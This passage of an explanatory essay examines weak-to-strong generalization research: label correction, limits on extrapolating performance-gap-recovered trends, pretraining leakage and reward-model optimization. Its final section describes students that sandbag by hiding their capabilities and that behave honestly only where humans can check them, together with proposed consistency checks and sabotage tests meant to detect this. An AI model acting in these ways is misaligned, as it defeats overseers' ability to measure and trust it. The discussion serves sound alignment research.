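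The trial on a larger model used Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Sonnet 4's training compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 60 times that of Qwen3-4B. According to the announcement, this trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 has apparently not been tested at this scale.

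The method in the trial corrects the weak labels before the student trains on them.

1. Ask the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several prompts and both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, based on its confidence and on the strength and stability of the student's preferences.
3. Combine the two sources with Bayes' rule to get a new probability for each label.
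4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat once.

Suppose the supervisor prefers answer B, and it chooses B 70% of the time when B is better and 30% of the time when A is better. If the student gives A a probability of 0.8, the corrected probability of A is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so the label changes from B to A. If the student is undecided at 0.5, the corrected probability is 0.30 and the label stays B. The method can correct labels only where the student has a clear opinion.

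On Sonnet 4, the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, so the method brought no clear gain. Wen and colleagues asked the model only for a single-token choice between A and B. Letting it reason first or scoring longer continuations might have produced clearer preferences, but they tried neither. The dataset changed along with the model, so the trial can't separate the effect of scale from that of the task.

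The trial also does not test the growth claim, which is about how PGR changes as the student grows and the training method stays the same. Suppose naive finetuning has a PGR of 0.2 with a small student and 0.3 with a large one, while a method tuned on the small student has PGRs of 0.9 and 0.4. PGR falls with size under the tuned method, even though it rises under naive finetuning and the tuned method does better at both sizes. Much of that fall would come from tuning the method on the small student.

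Tests on small models can also make a method look worse than it is. Wen and colleagues report that approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but might work on more capable ones. OpenAI's confidence loss helped mainly large students, so researchers who tested it only on small models would have rejected a useful method. Methods therefore also need tests on large models, and Anthropic still plans to study automated post-training further on production-grade models.

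## Extrapolating from the trend to superhuman models

An optimist can infer from OpenAI's language results that human supervision will work better on each new generation of models, including models more capable than any person. This inference needs four premises.

1. PGR rises with student size when the supervisor stays the same.
2. The rise continues beyond the sizes that anyone has tested.
3. It also holds on tasks that matter for alignment, such as judging whether an action is safe.
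4. Small models make the kinds of mistakes that human supervisors will make.

The first premise has the most direct evidence, but it held on OpenAI's language tasks and failed on chess, and the open comparisons can't settle whether it holds in general. The other three premises concern situations that no experiment has tested.

### What OpenAI concluded

Burns and colleagues conclude that naive human-level supervision "will be insufficient to align strong, superhuman models" and that the problem needs qualitatively new techniques. They don't extrapolate from the trend to superhuman models. They list as an open question whether scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to results at several sizes to predict results at other sizes, can reliably predict generalization error across many orders of magnitude.

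Some readers credit the paper with more than it showed, and the announcement makes one such misreading easy. In it, Burns and colleagues write that a GPT-2-level model can "elicit most of GPT‑4's capabilities". This refers to accuracy on language classification tasks, with the auxiliary confidence loss. Nobody used a GPT-2-level model to turn GPT-4 into a safe assistant. In a talk a few days before the paper came out, Collin Burns said one milestone to aim for was using only GPT-2 to align GPT-4 as well as it was aligned at the time. He added that even this would not be a solution to alignment.

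The forum post *is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* points out that weak-to-strong generalization was originally motivated as a model of the supervision problem on which researchers can develop methods, though another reading treats it as a technique that developers could adopt. The confidence loss is one method developed on this model, and Burns and colleagues call their methods proofs of concept that they don't recommend deploying.

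### How far the trend has to reach

The best optimistic argument about distance is that the trend doesn't have to hold all the way to superintelligence. OpenAI planned to align the first model capable of automating alignment research, then have that model work out how to align more capable ones. Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper, gives rough estimates of the distances in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, measured in effective pretraining compute, which also counts improvements in training methods. He puts the models the plan targets less than about four orders of magnitude above human level, and superintelligence more than ten. OpenAI's experiments covered about seven, so they included gaps as wide as the plan requires.

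Leike doesn't expect weak-to-strong training to cover all four orders of magnitude. The naive method might cover only one. He thinks people's ability to judge work they couldn't have produced adds one or two. The rest would have to come from scalable oversight, which means techniques that help people evaluate AI output, often with AI assistance. He calls the figure of four an educated guess with sizeable error bars.

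His figure for the naive method doesn't require PGR to rise. If the ceiling score rises evenly with each order of magnitude, a PGR of 25% across a four-order gap is equivalent to a gain of one order. His total would therefore hold with PGR constant at 25%, provided the other techniques contribute as much as he assumes.

Where the gap starts also matters. OpenAI's experiments span seven orders of magnitude but end at GPT-4, and a gap that starts at human level involves students more capable than any in the experiments. Leike also notes that models have uneven skills. By the time a model beats human alignment researchers at every relevant task, it will probably be far ahead of them on many, so the gap could exceed four orders of magnitude.

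The trend might also reverse. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a forum post from November 2025, argues that the effect must fail at some point as the gap between student and supervisor grows, because a strong enough student with enough data will learn the supervisor's errors. The post also explains why this could take a long time. Suppose the supervisor thinks a coin is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails. Labels sampled from the supervisor one flip at a time will look like flips of a fair coin. A student can have both of the supervisor's hypotheses but lack the hypothesis of a fair coin, so it can't reproduce the labels. The post compares this to emulating old video games, which takes far more computing power than the original consoles had.

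If this is right, students could copy fewer of their supervisors' errors as they get larger over a wide range of sizes, then start copying more once they are large enough. Improvement in generalization with model size within the tested range is compatible with that.

### Extending a line by four orders of magnitude

Even without such a turn, a trend measured over a limited range gives only a loose prediction. In this invented example, seven students learn from the same supervisor, and their compute spans three orders of magnitude.

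| Compute relative to the smallest student | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGR | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

With x for the number of orders of magnitude above the smallest student, the best-fitting line is

PGR = 0.20 + 0.06x.

The rise is statistically significant (p just under 0.01). The points scatter around the line with a standard deviation s of about 0.039. This value of s is optimistic, because with gaps of 0.20 and 1,000 test items per task, each point would have to average about five tasks to keep the scatter this small.

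The 95% confidence interval for the line extends on either side by

2.57 · s · √(1/7 + (x − 1.5)² / 7),

where 1.5 is the average x of the seven students. Far from that average, the interval widens almost in proportion to the distance.

| Student | x | Predicted PGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tested | 3 | 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.45 |
| One order beyond | 4 | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.54 |
| Four orders beyond | 7 | 0.62 | 0.41 to 0.83 |

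At the far end, the student may recover most of the gap or less than half of it, and this interval is based on a straight-line trend. Adding a squared term to let the trend bend barely changes the fit within the tested range. Four orders of magnitude beyond that range, however, the prediction becomes 0.51, with an interval from −1.05 to 2.07, which is too wide to be useful.

A curve with a plateau fits these seven points slightly better than the straight line does. In that curve, PGR rises from 0.20 by 0.07 per order of magnitude, then levels off at 0.375. It therefore predicts 0.375 for the distant student, which is below the line's whole interval. Choosing between the two would take results from larger students or a theoretical reason to expect one shape.

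### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

The fourth premise, that small models err as humans do, may partly hold. Some human mistakes are careless and differ from one rater to the next, so they partly cancel out. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh notes that people could label only the examples they are sure about, and that the structure of the data may be easier to learn than the labeler's biases. OpenAI's larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

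That last result may depend on the supervisor being a small model rather than a human. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict what people write, including their mistakes. OpenAI's student models had no comparable training in predicting the answers of small models. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency, and warn that it may inflate their results. A superhuman model might represent "what a human would say" so clearly that training on human labels leads it to imitate humans.

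Mistakes that most raters share, such as a weakness for flattering answers, don't cancel out. They are also regular enough to learn.

This difference would bend the trend downwards, because larger models are better at predicting people. Suppose a supervisor is 70% accurate and every student agrees with it on 95% of the items the supervisor gets right. A small student copies 70% of the supervisor's errors, so the student's accuracy is 75.5%. With a ceiling of 85%, its PGR is 37%. A larger student has a ceiling of 92%.

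| Larger student | Share of errors copied | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies less, as OpenAI found with model supervisors | 50% | 81.5% | 52% |
| Copies more, as might happen with human supervisors | 90% | 69.5% | −2% |

As students become more capable, weak-to-strong generalization can improve or worsen, depending only on whether larger students copy fewer or more of their supervisors' errors. OpenAI's experiment, which put the supervisor's label in every prompt, showed how badly naive finetuning does when copying is trivial, but not how close human supervision would come to that case. Burns and colleagues propose a more direct check, in which people at the level of third-grade pupils supervise the strongest models. The open experiments described earlier all used models as supervisors.

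Newer student models may already be closer to the case where humans are the supervisors. According to the 2025 forum post, a base model trained on a lot of text by its weak supervisor could easily mimic that supervisor. A replication with such a student might show a weaker effect than OpenAI's but be a better guide to human supervision.

### Answers the student has already read

The other difference Burns and colleagues stress is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining data very probably contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, for example on web forums. A student that has seen people answer such questions correctly may need only a hint about which behaviour the trainer wants. Pretraining data would contain no such examples of superhuman knowledge. A model might acquire that knowledge indirectly, for instance through reinforcement learning, and it could be harder to elicit.

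Leakage of tasks into the pretraining data probably makes weak-to-strong generalization improve more with model size than it otherwise would. Larger models retain more of that data, so their abilities on familiar tasks should be easier to elicit. On unfamiliar tasks, generalization might improve less with size or not at all.

Readers on alignment forums saw how well the largest models did with prompts alone. They argued that if a few examples in a prompt produce most of the gain, the student doesn't need finetuning on the task, and the weak labels only bring out knowledge it already has. An audience member at Burns's talk asked whether ignoring the weak supervision altogether would do better. Burns replied that prompting without examples is competitive only for the very largest models, and that finetuning on weak labels does significantly better for smaller ones.

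Burns and colleagues also reply that prompts with weakly labeled examples did worse than prompts with correct ones, so the weak supervision problem remains. They suspect, but had not tested, that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because a prompt encourages the model to imitate human text, while finetuning encourages it to output what it has learned, however it learned it. If so, the success of prompting overstates how much leakage helped the finetuned students.

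These replies support the claim that students outperform their supervisors. They give less support to the claim that PGR grows with model size, because prompting caught up with naive finetuning at the sizes where PGR was highest. Leakage is therefore the most plausible explanation at the top of the language curve, which is also the part an optimist would extend.

OpenAI partly addresses this with its image recognition experiment, which used AlexNet and the two DINO models. Leakage of this kind is impossible there because the DINO models had never seen a category label. AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images sorted into categories. The researchers trained the students on these labels and tested them on another 10,000 photographs.

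Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so weak labels can elicit knowledge that a model has never seen anyone express, even when the model can't be prompted. But the stronger student had a lower PGR (41.5%) than the weaker one (57.8%). Two students are too few to establish a falling trend, especially since the weaker one trained for 20 passes and the stronger one for 5. Still, this is OpenAI's only experiment free of this leakage, and it doesn't support a rising trend.

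The 2025 forum post argues more broadly that if the method works by steering the student towards the best-matching behaviour in its pretraining data, its limit is roughly the best human performance in that data. The post allows that a model might exceed this limit by relying on its own built-in tendencies to generalize, which helped ChatGPT answer questions nobody had asked before. That would be a different mechanism from the one OpenAI described, and success on familiar benchmarks is weak evidence that it works.

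### Reward modeling is closest to the intended use

The third premise is that the trend holds on tasks that matter for alignment. Burns and colleagues would like to elicit several abilities from a superhuman model: recognising unsafe behaviour, telling true statements from false ones, judging whether an action follows the user's instructions, and finding security holes in code. For this reason, *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* runs the experiment on tasks closer to these.

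Of OpenAI's three tasks, reward modeling is closest to this use. Many of Leike's proposals for combining weak-to-strong training with scalable oversight involve training a strong reward model on human judgements, then using it to train other models.

In OpenAI's reward modeling task, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually about 10%, and it rose little or not at all with student size. If PGR stays at 10% while the gap between supervisor and ceiling grows from 20 to 30 points, the part the student fails to recover grows from 18 to 27 points.

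Extra training on the conversations raised PGR, so the low figure isn't a fixed limit. But the correct labels in this experiment were human preferences, so even a student with a PGR of 100% would only have matched a model trained to predict what people prefer. The experiment doesn't show whether weak labels can teach a model to recognise a good answer that people would reject.

These difficulties seem to have reduced interest in the method. According to the 2025 forum post, one of the paper's authors, when asked about the method, said they hadn't been working on it because it sometimes doesn't work.

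Where people can't rate outputs reliably, one alternative is to stop using ratings and tell the model in words what outcome they want. This would avoid training on bad labels, but it also relies on generalization, because the model would have to follow instructions as faithfully on tasks that nobody can check as it does on tasks that people can.

Ansh suggests a way to make that bet smaller. People can check results in some hard fields, which may include the design of secure cryptographic protocols. Developers could train a model there with strong supervision and rely on its abilities carrying over to alignment research, instead of training on easy problems and hoping for good results on hard ones. They could also test this on the model they plan to deploy, without extrapolating from smaller ones. Ansh expects supervision will eventually have to carry over to harder tasks as well, but perhaps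 only after AI systems have done much of the safety research.

### Averages and worst cases

OpenAI's headline figures are medians, and a median PGR of 80% over 22 datasets is possible even if ten of them have a PGR of zero. Burns said in his talk that the confidence loss brought large improvements on about three quarters of the language tasks. Someone building a safety classifier needs to know whether safety tasks are among those or in the remaining quarter.

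Each dataset's PGR is an average too. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student with a PGR of 80% scores 84% and gets 16 out of 100 items wrong. PGR doesn't depend on which items those are, so a missed security hole counts as one error in its test, just as a misjudged film review does in its own.

A reward model's rare mistakes also matter more once another model trains against it, because that training searches for high-scoring answers. Suppose 1% of possible answers are harmful ones that the reward model mistakenly scores above all others. Picking one answer at random gives one of these 1% of the time, while picking the highest-scoring of 100 random answers gives one about 63% of the time. OpenAI's experiments did not include this step, and Burns and colleagues list robustness to such optimization as an open problem.

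Nobody would have the correct labels needed to calculate PGR for real superhuman models. When an audience member asked how anyone would know whether the training had worked, Burns suggested checking how many different ways of generalizing fit the same supervision. If several do and their predictions disagree, people shouldn't trust the result. He described this as work still to be done.

### Students that hide what they know

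All of this assumes that the student isn't working against its supervisors. Burns and colleagues say their plan assumes that pretrained base models are highly intelligent but have no long-term goals of their own, and so aren't deceptive.

A violation of this assumption wouldn't show up in PGR, which uses the ceiling score as the measure of the student's full ability. Suppose a supervisor scores 60% and a student trained on its labels scores 70%. The student could reach 90% but holds back even when it trains on correct labels, so the measured ceiling is 75%. PGR is then 67%, although the student has shown only a third of the improvement it is capable of. If larger models were better at holding back, PGR could rise with size for that reason alone.

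A deceptive student could also answer honestly where people can check its answers and behave differently elsewhere. Leike describes relying on answers that nobody can check as a "leap of faith on generalization". He expects superhuman models to understand when people are taking this leap, which makes it a natural time for a model to act against them. He would rather use weak-to-strong training as one of many consistency checks than take the leap. For example, people could compare a model's claims with those of copies trained on human labels, with its answers to rephrased versions of the same question, and with what researchers can see of its internal workings. With each added check, a model needs to be more capable to lie consistently.

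Ansh proposes testing for deception directly. One team of researchers would train copies of the model to sabotage a supervision method, and another team would have to show that the method still works on those copies. This test may be too harsh on methods that examine a model's internal features, since the first team could alter those features in ways that a real deceptive model might not be able to. Ansh thinks it is unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on a model that is scheming against its supervisors.
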